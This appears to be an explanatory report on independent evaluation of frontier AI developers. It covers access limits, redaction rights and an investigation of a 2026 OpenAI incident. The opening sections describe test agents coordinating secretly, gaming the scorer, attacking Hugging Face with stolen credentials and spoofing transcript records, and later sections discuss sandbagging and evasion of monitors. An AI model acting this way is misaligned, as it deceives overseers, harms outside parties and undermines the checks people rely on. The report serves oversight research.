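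The attack grew out of ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through a specified weakness and retrieve a "flag", data that proves it got in. The test's designers estimated that perhaps 30 to 40% of the tasks were impossible. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they shared a store of software packages. One agent noticed that it could create folders there whose names other agents could read, so it used a folder name to ask for help.

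About 1,200 agents eventually used this improvised message board and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. They found a way to calculate the flags within four hours, according to the short summary *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026). But they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and disqualify anyone who had cheated. OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have submitted the calculated flags and passed.

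Hundreds of agents spent days trying to make cheating look legitimate. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Many recognised in their reasoning that this was outside their task, and some called it unethical, but that rarely stopped them. The investigators found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that alerted one.

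The agents also learned to falsify their own records. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts contain a "spoofed" action, in which the transcript shows a false result or a different command from the one that ran. All the cases the investigators found were small tests of the technique.

### How two days became six

The original plan was for two days on site. On the first visit, which ended on 31 July, the researchers began with part of the message board and about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. They asked for more, and OpenAI provided about 200 further transcripts and the full board, although the full board didn't arrive until late on the last day. In their first draft, the researchers warned that they couldn't draw confident conclusions.

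On 3 August the evaluators proposed a broader set of data, but offered to proceed without it if they could describe what was missing. OpenAI chose this option because assembling the broader set would take too long. It invited them back for 5 and 6 August to clarify how it had selected the existing transcripts. OpenAI had found those transcripts by searching for signs of intrusion.

During this second visit, the researchers tested whether the transcripts were complete. They took 100 random messages from the board and searched the transcripts for the agent that wrote each one. Fifteen of the messages were about the Hugging Face attack, and the researchers could identify the agent for only three of those. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and identified the agent for six. It then repeated the test with about 300 messages about the attack and concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of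 the relevant activity.

OpenAI then provided about 1,200 transcripts for a third visit on 15 and 16 August, some of which the researchers already had. It used a simple rule to select ExploitGym agents whose transcripts mentioned the message board. When the researchers repeated their test, they traced 93 of 100 messages to the exact action that produced them and another six to a likely author. They estimate that they ended up with a bit over 90% of the activity on the board.

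The extra days changed the findings as well as the coverage. The investigators discovered the successful spoofing only on the third visit, so a report written after the planned two days would have left it out. OpenAI deserves some credit for confirming a serious gap in its own data and then helping to close it.

The public report is less detailed than the private one. OpenAI could remove any non-public information, and it allowed 30 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning, while the private report had over 100. Wijk and colleagues paraphrased some of the other excerpts. They state that, apart from the redactions they note, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

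They also write that they were aware they "might incentivize AI developers not to bring external researchers in" after future incidents, and that this affected their judgment calls during drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their substantive claims, and the concern evidently didn't suppress the main findings, since the report contains plenty that embarrasses OpenAI. But they don't identify the passages it affected, and a reader can't tell whether a less worried team would have used harsher words or emphasised different things.

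### The developer supplies the evidence

The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, so OpenAI's staff retrieved the data they asked for. The investigators also relied on OpenAI's assurance that nobody had redacted the transcripts, though they noticed no sign of redaction.

Tracing messages was a good defence because it compares two sets of records, so it can reveal when an agent's messages are on the board but its transcript is missing. The early result was weak by itself, since three successes out of 15 are compatible with coverage anywhere from about 4% to 48%. This made OpenAI's larger sample valuable. The final result is much stronger, because if agents outside the dataset had written 5% of the messages, a random sample of 100 would include at most one of theirs only about 4% of the time.

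However, this method can't detect an agent that is missing from both sets. A developer that wanted to hide an episode could delete both the messages and the transcript. Nothing suggests that OpenAI did this, but the method could not have ruled it out.

Brundage and colleagues also propose that an auditor rerun some of the company's own tests to see whether the results match, or compare statistical patterns in a model's output to confirm that the model under audit is the one the public uses. For the higher levels, they suggest cryptographic records of where data came from, which would make later changes detectable. These checks make it harder for a company to deceive an auditor, but the auditor can only check records it knows exist.

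The models may also have altered the evidence. By 19 July, agents had gained administrator rights over the system that held the message board, and OpenAI made the investigators' copy on 20 July. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that agents changed the board in any way that mattered, partly because every attempt they saw failed, but they couldn't rule it out. Better cooperation from the developer would not fix this, because the developer may not know that its records are wrong.

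### There is too much to read

Three people had six days to review the 1,300 transcripts, many of which ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. Even if the transcripts averaged only one million tokens, or about 750,000 words, one person reading full time would need around 30 years to finish them.

They therefore gave most of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. These agents searched all the transcripts twelve times, each time for a particular kind of behaviour, and wrote well over a thousand pages. The agents also made mistakes that the researchers didn't notice for some time. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets.

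The AI analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they studied. One attacking agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-looking description, and the analyst's write-up didn't make clear that this was deceptive. Wijk told The Indian Express that the analysis was "very credulous". Another reason for caution is that about 5% of the agents involved in the attack ran on GPT-5.6 Sol too. The researchers didn't catch any analyst lying, but they aren't confident they would have noticed.

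To address this, they read selected passages themselves, improved their instructions and checked samples by hand. This works much better for some findings than for others. When an AI analyst reports a spoofed command, a person can open the transcript and see it, so 96 is a fairly safe minimum. A finding that something was rare or absent depends on how much the analysts missed. The sweep for spoofing missed the agent that had founded the message board, even though that agent was known to have spoofed. The share of agents interested in tampering with their transcripts was 20% or about 50%, depending on how strictly the analysts applied the term.

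The finding that agents rarely tried to deceive humans is therefore less reliable than the finding that they faked commands. Readers should allow for the same difference in any report based on a large body of logs. A few verified episodes can be enough to show a problem, but a report of no problem is reliable only if the search would have found one.

### Models may behave differently when tested

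A model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would, or it may hide what it can do, which researchers call *sandbagging*. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research raised the concern that Claude Sonnet 4.5's low rate of deceiving testers might have reflected its awareness of being evaluated.

To investigate this, evaluators can read the chain of thought for signs that the model suspects a test, retrain the model to bring out hidden abilities, or look for internal signals associated with lying. An embedded evaluator can also compare test results with transcripts of the model's ordinary work inside the company. The comparison should reveal a model that behaves well in tests and badly at work, unless the model also treats its ordinary work as a test.

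The ExploitGym agents reasoned carefully about who would read their transcripts and tried to falsify the record of their actions, but they showed no sign of trying to disguise their reasoning, which discussed the falsification openly. Wijk and colleagues aren't sure why, but suggest it may be related to OpenAI's practice of avoiding training on chains of thought. Such reasoning is very useful evidence for now, but evaluators have little reason to assume that future models, or models from developers with other training practices, will be as open.

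Looking inside a model may eventually be a better defence, because a model that writes misleading reasoning might still carry internal traces of what it is doing. Charnock and colleagues cite research that finds representations of "lying" and "honesty" inside models. Such a signal can give evaluators a reason to look closer, but its absence doesn't show that a model is honest.

### The methods are immature

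Cotra's doubt about whether anyone can yet "audit" a model's intentions also applies to her own team's investigation. The researchers could measure their accuracy where they had known answers. For instance, the transcripts lacked times for individual actions, so the researchers estimated them from moments when an agent saw a clock. To test these estimates, they hid about 139,000 of the known times and tried to predict them. Half of the predictions were within about 12 seconds and 99.8% were within five minutes, but the worst was off by about nine hours.

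They had no such answer key for what the agents were trying to achieve. An AI classifier sorted the messages into 56 kinds of work, but it was so bad at distinguishing attempts to trick the scorer from attempts to tamper with transcripts that the researchers merged the two. This was honest, but it lost a distinction that matters for judging how far the agents would go to conceal what they had done.

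Tests of a model's abilities have a similar weakness, because the results depend on how skilfully the evaluator prompts the model. Charnock and colleagues therefore warn that querying alone can't give high confidence. Evaluators respond by repeating tests, trying stronger methods and stating their uncertainty. These steps help more with questions about what a model can do than with questions about what it would do in a situation that hasn't arisen yet.

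METR's July proposal included the question of whether the agents would have been willing to do something more harmful under other circumstances. The Hugging Face investigation did not cover it. The researchers would have struggled to answer it anyway, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the main model after the attack, and nobody could run new experiments on it.

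## How does a developer's distrust limit what evaluators see?

A developer that doesn't trust an evaluator to keep its secrets may withhold records even if they show no safety problems, because the records could reveal a training method that gives it an advantage over competitors.

### What developers are afraid of losing

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, list what a developer may want to keep private, including the model's weights (the numbers training produces, which a thief could copy to get the whole model), its architecture, the training methods and data, and details of its safeguards. They cite an estimate that better methods halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. By that estimate, a rival that learned 16 months' worth of new methods could match a model's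 performance with a quarter of the computing power it would otherwise need.

Some motives for secrecy are less respectable. Bucknall and colleagues note that a developer may keep its training data private to protect itself from copyright claims. It may also be vague about which version of a model it is submitting for testing, so that it can submit a cautious version and sell a more useful one. An outsider who is told that something is confidential can't easily tell which motive the developer has.

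Evaluators need much of the information that developers protect as trade secrets. For example, GPT-4 could draw a unicorn by writing code, which is less impressive if its training data contained many similar drawings. Only someone who can inspect the data can judge how impressive the drawing is. A person familiar with past dealings between evaluators and AI companies told Reuters that this overlap between trade secrets and evidence of risk can lead to arguments (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*).

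### What the precautions protect and what they cost

Model weights are enormous files, but a person can remember a clever training method, so a precaution that protects one may be useless for the other.

METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August 2026 to test its system for monitoring AI agents. They worked on OpenAI's devices, which CNA reported "never left the premises". This restriction makes it hard to copy weights or code, but evaluators can still remember ideas. It also means that evaluators can't use some of their own tools or work elsewhere, and that the developer may be able to see every search they make.

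Escorts can stop an evaluator from photographing a screen or opening an unrelated project. OpenAI's staff accompanied both researchers in the summer exercise, and Reuters reported in October that AI companies were discussing having employees observe embedded teams. But an engineer is less likely to admit that her team ignores alerts if a colleague is listening. The escort also learns what the evaluator suspects before the evaluator has any evidence.

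The summer exercise suggests that evaluators can still do useful work under these two precautions. The researchers had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff, and discovered several new vulnerabilities, including one that could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. But an escort's presence doesn't affect whether code has a vulnerability, so we can learn little from this success about how escorts affect what people are willing to say.

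A developer that chooses which employees an evaluator may speak to can keep the conversation away from unrelated secrets, but the evaluator may then never meet the person who knows about a problem. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees "help you find your blind spots". A developer could exclude a helpful employee without meaning to, because neither side knew whom to ask.

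Reuters also reported discussions about preventing evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. Such a ban would address the ideas evaluators remember, which a company laptop does not. But someone who has worked at two companies can notice that one lacks a safeguard the other considers basic, and a ban would make such comparisons rarer. It would also strain a small profession. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, according to CNBC (2026), and six of them are already at Anthropic. METR could manage a ban on individuals, but a ban on whole organisations would force it to choose between Anthropic and OpenAI.

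### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI's November 2026 agreements combine several of these precautions. The table summarises their terms, as given in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, much of which Mowshowitz quotes, and in the assessors' announcements. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its answers or actions.

| Assessor | Question | What it can examine | Limits |
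|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research (six people, four months) | Could models covertly work against OpenAI, and would OpenAI notice? | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, reinforcement learning records, flagged behaviour | Agreed claims, models and periods; employees OpenAI has authorised |
| METR | How did models misbehave in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and what did its tests miss? | Samples of checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | That run only, in the first phase |
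| Transluce (six weeks from early December) | How well do OpenAI's own alignment tests detect deception and similar behaviour? | A handful of models with their chains of thought, selected tests, many transcripts, safety documents | OpenAI approves the team and decides on requests for more access |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training, and how can OpenAI correct it? | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Described only in general terms |

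Apollo's terms are the most explicit about what OpenAI may withhold. OpenAI can withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property, but it agreed not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. That promise is valuable, but Apollo will struggle to check whether OpenAI is keeping it, because Apollo would usually have to see a file to judge whether it is too sensitive to share.

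METR can set its own priorities within the chosen run and design its own experiments. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the assessment would be "less expansive" than the one METR had proposed in October. METR and OpenAI have also preliminarily agreed on another test of OpenAI's monitoring.

Under the pilot described in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce can appeal disagreements to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. OpenAI can still refuse access, but Transluce will publish what access it requested, what OpenAI declined, and how this affected its conclusions.

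### How far this is from employee-level access

Some of these restrictions are compatible with Sam Altman's September pledge. OpenAI's own researchers presumably use company devices too, and METR's team at Anthropic works on company laptops.

An employee studying whether models deceive their developer could normally ask any colleague about it. But if an OpenAI employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Von Arx also pointed out that none of the four assessors can read the company's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work, and she thought only two were really allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI answered that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list.

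Altman also endorsed a proposal for ongoing access, but the November agreements provide only six weeks or four months. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to employee-level access. It expects to do a more complete assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, although the details aren't final. The agreements therefore fall short of the pledge, but OpenAI could still fulfil it later.

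Some restrictions probably result from limited staff time rather than distrust. Staff have to find the records, remove personal data and explain what the files mean, and a company may start with records from one training run because that is all they can prepare in time. Limited staff time becomes a less convincing explanation if the assessors ask for records that are easy to provide and OpenAI still refuses.

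### The dispute with Apollo

In early December 2026, Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, complained publicly that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access the company planned to give. He was disappointed by what he saw as an attempt to influence decisions while talks were still open. Infobae, relaying TechCrunch's reporting, adds that Chen described the access as covering OpenAI's largest training run so far, with transcripts, monitors and contact with staff, and said Apollo could ask for more.

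Both descriptions could be accurate, because OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run contains a great deal of material but is only one part of one model's training. The disagreement seems to be about whether this run is the starting point or the whole assignment. OpenAI's November announcement gives each side some support. It described access for the "first stage" of Apollo's work, which implies that more could follow, but it also promised "selected public and unreleased models", in the plural.

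Reinforcement learning is a sensible place for evaluators to begin. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) cites joint work with OpenAI in which models increasingly favoured the preferences of whoever graded them over users' instructions as reinforcement learning progressed. But Apollo also has to assess whether models have attempted subversion during internal use, and it can't determine that from the records of a training run.

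Nightingale argued in a memo that Apollo's access was less than OpenAI had announced and "insufficient" for what Apollo must check. Nightingale's researchers think Apollo will probably have to report that it couldn't reach a conclusion.

A clean report is much weaker evidence when the evaluator's scope is narrow. In the earlier example, the developer gives a flaw a 10% chance, and a clean report from a fair evaluator who examined everything lowers this to about 2%. If the flaw is equally likely to be in any of five training runs and the evaluator sees only one, a clean report lowers the chance only to about 9%, so the developer learns almost nothing. A narrow scope weakens a documented adverse finding much less.

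Neither side has publicly identified a request that OpenAI refused, and OpenAI has not said which part of Meinke's statement was inaccurate, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI firmly refused Apollo or the two were still negotiating. A dated list of Apollo's requests and OpenAI's answers would resolve most of this uncertainty.

### The dismissed researchers

Evaluators also depend on what employees feel free to tell them, and OpenAI's dismissal of Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni may have affected this. On 1 October, OpenAI initially said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", as quoted in AFP's *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*, which drew on The Wall Street Journal, reported that the company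 accused them of passing material to an outside AI safety organisation, among other things. The reports did not identify the material or the organisation.

Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR and Redwood during the Hugging Face investigation. He said OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, although "talking to METR" was his job, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to make sure AI models can still be monitored. The three fired researchers wrote in an open letter that Balesni took care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. Geo News' *OpenAI says it has fired three researchers for violating sensitive information policy* (2026) reported that they also denied being the source of an article in The Information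 about security concerns.

OpenAI replied on 9 October that its investigation had found a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described. The company said it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and is "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes, according to the statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*. It declined to discuss individual cases in detail. OpenAI may well have had good grounds for the firings, but outsiders can't check either side's account.

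The effect on other employees is the same whoever is right. According to CNBC, Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to third parties. This account is second-hand and comes from someone in a dispute with the company. Still, an employee who sees colleagues dismissed over contacts with evaluators, and doesn't know exactly what they did wrong, has a reason to say less than the rules allow. She would be safest saying only what her manager had approved, and the evaluators might not realise that anything was missing.

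A developer needs to be able to punish leaks, because inviting outsiders in would otherwise be reckless. It could reduce the side effects of punishing them by telling staff in writing what they may share with evaluators, and by explaining any dismissal in enough detail that other staff can see what was not allowed.

### When suspicion is justified

The history of weapons inspections in Iraq shows that a host's distrust can be justified. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) was responsible for finding and eliminating Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. Iraq repeatedly accused UNSCOM's inspectors of spying for the United States. In 1999 The Washington Post reported that American intelligence services had placed agents and listening equipment in the inspection teams for three years to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military, without UNSCOM's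 knowledge. Iraq's accusations had earlier looked like an excuse because it had denied having an offensive biological weapons programme until 1995.

Iraq was therefore partly right about the spying, but it had also hidden weapons programmes. This concealment made the problem worse, because UNSCOM needed help from foreign governments, including their intelligence services, to find what Iraq was hiding, and helping gave those governments an opportunity to spy. The inspectors left in December 1998, and United Nations inspections for these weapons did not resume until late 2002, under a new body that employed its inspectors directly instead of borrowing them from governments.

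AI developers host evaluators voluntarily, whereas Iraq accepted inspectors under sanctions and the threat of force. There is also less evidence so far that evaluators have betrayed their hosts. Reuters' account of the October talks describes the companies' fear of leaks but no case of an embedded evaluator taking secrets to a rival.

The Iraqi case shows that trusting each inspector may not be enough. UNSCOM's leaders could be honest and still bring in someone else's equipment. Similarly, a foreign intelligence service could hack a loyal evaluator's laptop, so a developer can reasonably insist on its own devices without suspecting anyone. The case for letting the developer choose whom evaluators talk to is weaker, because that restriction does little against a hacked laptop and makes it easier to hide a problem.

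### What technology can do about distrust

Bucknall and colleagues say there is a privacy problem when an evaluator needs information that a model's owner wants to keep from it. They point out that evaluators have secrets too. If the owner also needs something that the evaluator wants to keep private, they call it a *mutual privacy problem*.

An evaluator may want to hide its test questions, while the developer wants to know what the evaluator is doing on its systems. Company devices and escorts protect the developer's secrets partly by letting it see the evaluator's. If the developer's systems record the test questions, those questions could end up in the next model's training data, and a good score would then mean little. Bucknall and colleagues note that this concern led the makers of the ARC-AGI benchmark to test OpenAI's o3 model only on a "semi-private" set of questions and hold back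 their most protected set. They also argue that current arrangements neglect evaluators' privacy in particular.

The simplest technical remedy is a secure environment, a closed computer system in which evaluators can work with sensitive material but can't copy it out. This protects weights and data well, but it doesn't stop evaluators from remembering what they see. A developer that runs the system can also usually see the evaluators' tests.

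Some chips can protect both sides by running a program in a sealed area of memory that even the computer's owner can't read. The developer would load its encrypted model, the evaluator would load its encrypted questions, and the chip would release only the score. The chip can also sign a statement identifying the program it ran, so each side can check that the other didn't change the test. Both must still trust the chip's manufacturer, and the chip must withstand an attacker who has physical possession of it.

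Cryptography can help evaluators detect whether a developer has swapped model versions. When a checkpoint is finished, the developer gives the evaluator a short fingerprint computed from the file. The fingerprint reveals practically nothing about the weights, but changing even one weight would change it. The developer can later use a *zero-knowledge proof*, which proves a statement without revealing the information behind it, to show that the fingerprinted model produced a particular answer. For large models, such proofs still take far more computing than producing the answer.

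All these methods work best when the evaluator already knows what to test. The Hugging Face investigators didn't know, and found the spoofed commands by reading transcripts, asking for more and following up what looked odd. A sealed chip that returns only a score doesn't allow this. Fingerprints show that a developer hasn't altered the checkpoints it disclosed, but not that it disclosed them all. Interviews are even harder to protect by technical means, since an engineer's account of an ignored warning is useful only if the evaluator hears it.

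Sometimes a finding includes information the developer wants to keep secret. If an evaluator discovers that a particular way of rewarding a model taught it to deceive, a useful warning would have to describe the method, and rivals could learn from the description. Secure rooms and encrypted chips can't solve this problem, because the evaluator has to reveal that information to explain the danger.

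## Who decides what evaluators may publish?

When a finding contains a developer's secrets, someone has to decide how much of it to publish. In September 2026 Amodei wrote that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI agreed days later that they should have "editorial independence", according to Reuters. Anthropic and OpenAI also want to keep trade secrets from being published, so an evaluator's independence depends on what the developer may remove.

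### Four kinds of control

*Redaction* is the removal of information from a report at the developer's request before publication. A developer can have more or less power over publication than this.

| Developer's right | What it can keep from the public | What a reader can still infer |
|---|---|---|
| Veto over the whole report | Everything | Little from silence, unless readers know that a report was due |
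| Redaction of anything non-public | Any evidence from inside the company | The evaluator's conclusions, but perhaps not whether the evidence supports them |
| Redaction of named categories | Evidence of those kinds | What sort of evidence is missing, and that the rest is there |
| Review for factual accuracy | Nothing, if the evaluator insists | The full findings, though perhaps in milder words |

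A veto protects a developer best when few outsiders know about the assessment. In the earlier example, the public gives the flaw a 30% chance before any report and 77% after an adverse one. Suppose the public fully trusts the evaluator, and the developer approves every clean report and blocks every adverse one. If people know that a report was due, they can work out why it never appeared, and silence should also raise their estimate to 77%. If half of all assessments end without a report for innocent reasons, silence raises it only to 41%. If nobody outside has heard of the assessment, silence doesn't change their estimate at all.

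A developer with the right to redact anything non-public could remove nearly all the evidence and leave only the conclusions, because almost everything an embedded evaluator learns is non-public. METR worked under a similar rule for its first Frontier Risk Report. It wrote private reports for Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and each company then approved which non-public evidence METR could publish, according to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*.

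A report with redactions tells readers much more if the developer may remove only named categories of information. If the only category is customer data, a gap in the report should not conceal that a manager ignored a warning. This works only if the evaluator can object when the developer interprets a category too broadly.

A developer's comments can change a report even when the evaluator is free to ignore them. Reuters noted that METR and Redwood edited the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their Hugging Face report in response to OpenAI's feedback. Such edits may make a report fairer or only soften it, and readers who haven't seen the earlier draft can't tell which.

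### The October negotiations

As recently as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on, according to one of them.

Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe "all" of its discussions. It said it had told evaluators it had worked with before that they control their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they publish. For new evaluators, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. It said that it normally redacts confidential information and that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions.

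These replies are consistent with much of what the sources described. Anthropic confirmed that it wanted a veto over some evaluators. OpenAI denied wanting one over the full text, but a right to remove whatever it considers confidential can have a similar effect if it defines "confidential" broadly. Reuters saw one existing contract that could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Technology companies commonly write such clauses, but evaluators, unlike ordinary suppliers, need to publish what they learn to do their job.

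On 14 October METR proposed its own conditions, including private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Anthropic announced its new arrangements the next day.

### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, which CNA described as follows.

| Tier | Who is in it | What they see | Who approves publication |
|---|---|---|---|
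| First | SecureBio | Material for narrowly scoped investigations | Anthropic |
| Second | Nobody named | More information | No approval needed; Anthropic can redact, and evaluators can publicly challenge redactions |
| Third | METR | Employee-like access | Similar to the second tier |

Anthropic said its partnerships with evaluators other than METR were at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights. Faculty is among these evaluators, though the reports don't assign it to a tier. Anthropic will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish once SecureBio finishes its current review.

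An evaluator's freedom to publish thus depends partly on Anthropic's trust in it. Anthropic told Reuters that it wants to approve new evaluators' reports while they learn how its models operate and "establish a working relationship". This is reasonable, because a newcomer can mistake a harmless quirk for a dangerous one, or publish a detail without realising it gives away a training method. Without control over their first reports, Anthropic might also refuse to admit inexperienced groups, which would leave all the work to the few established evaluators.

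But a veto is a blunt answer to these worries. If Anthropic doubts an evaluator's competence, it can review a draft for errors and publish a reply to anything it still thinks is wrong. If it doubts the evaluator's discretion, it can redact confidential details. A veto also lets it block a report that is accurate and contains no secrets, which is useful mainly to a developer that doubts the evaluator's fairness or dislikes the result.

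Rumman Chowdhury, a former American science envoy for AI who runs Humane Intelligence, objects that developers' control over access gives them leverage over what evaluators report. She told Reuters that evaluators know, "whether explicitly or implicitly", that their privileged access "comes at a cost". The tiers add to this leverage, because a new evaluator hoping for promotion has more to lose from a harsh first report than one that already has full rights. Outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic promoted an evaluator for being careful or for being agreeable unless the company publishes its criteria and applies them to evaluators who have criticised it.

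### METR's report on how fast Anthropic is speeding up

METR's most important publication so far from its work inside Anthropic is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. METR wanted to know how much AI is accelerating AI research and development there. If AI systems greatly speed up the creation of their successors, dangerous abilities could emerge before anyone is ready for them.

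METR's staff worked on the estimate from 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic provided free use of its models.

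The access was unusually deep but incomplete. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR as writing that the interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics and that Anthropic withheld relevant information in a small number of cases. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR also neither requested nor received a chance to try the unreleased models.

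METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. It added that a rate of 1.3 or 3 times the old one would not be surprising. Most of the team accepted the central estimate.

The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen at an estimated 1.9 times the earlier rate. The 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. According to Brinsa, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 when METR changed its assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

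Including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR offers two explanations: the index may have understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

The cause is harder to establish than the speed. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not responsible. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but considers this very uncertain and thinks other factors probably mattered a lot in late 2025. One Anthropic researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees in informal Slack polls estimated, on average, that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these polls as very loose evidence. An engineer who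 writes code 12 times faster may still wait just as long for a training run.

METR also found no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop further progress within a year. But its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as Anthropic gave it more detail, so it isn't confident about this either.

### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR writes that it removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR could still freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk. Much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently.

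The redactions probably matter less for estimating speed than for judging whether the acceleration will continue. METR saw the redacted evidence and still considered anything from 1.3 to 3 plausible, which is hardly narrower than the 1.1 to 2.9 from its published benchmark analyses. The two ranges measure different things, but the redacted evidence evidently didn't settle the rate. For the question of whether the acceleration will continue, readers are missing METR's analysis of the bottlenecks, which Mowshowitz says Anthropic redacted.

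Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing exactly what drives the speedup would reveal commercially sensitive information and give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. The second reason is serious, since faster progress is the danger METR is warning about. It also coincides with Anthropic's commercial interest, and nobody outside can judge how much of the removed material would have helped a rival.

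Anthropic does not seem to have used its right to protect its image. In its public risk report in August, it wrote that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. Brinsa reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate only slightly under two and called it "plausible" that the true figure exceeded two, though it thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR wrote that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

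METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but said those models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold. The review's criticisms relied on non-public material, so Anthropic could presumably have tried to remove much of the support for them, but it let METR publish them.

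### Which terms applied

On 15 October, Anthropic announced a limited right to redact what METR's embedded team publishes. CNA reported that it covers areas such as customer data, legally privileged information and certain details of model architecture. Anthropic had a much broader right over a report METR published three weeks later, from which it could remove anything non-public.

McCandlish wrote that the acceleration study "began well before and is separate from" the embedded evaluators Anthropic had promised in September. The study's last two weeks overlapped with the embedded team's presence, but METR's description of the redaction right shows that the broader terms governed the report. The report therefore does not show that Anthropic abandoned the new terms, and it is poor evidence of how the company will treat the embedded team's reports.

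Growth in training efficiency and the reasons for it don't obviously belong to any of the new categories. Yet in the same October announcement, Anthropic gave "compute or training information" as an example of what it can't share publicly. If the embedded team studies acceleration next year, Anthropic will have to either allow the publication of evidence like what it removed in November or interpret "areas such as" broadly enough to withhold it.

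### The right to disclose limits

METR could tell readers about the November redactions because it had negotiated a *right to disclose limits*, the right to say publicly what an evaluator could not see or publish. It could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Under the October terms, METR can also publicly dispute a redaction, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information.

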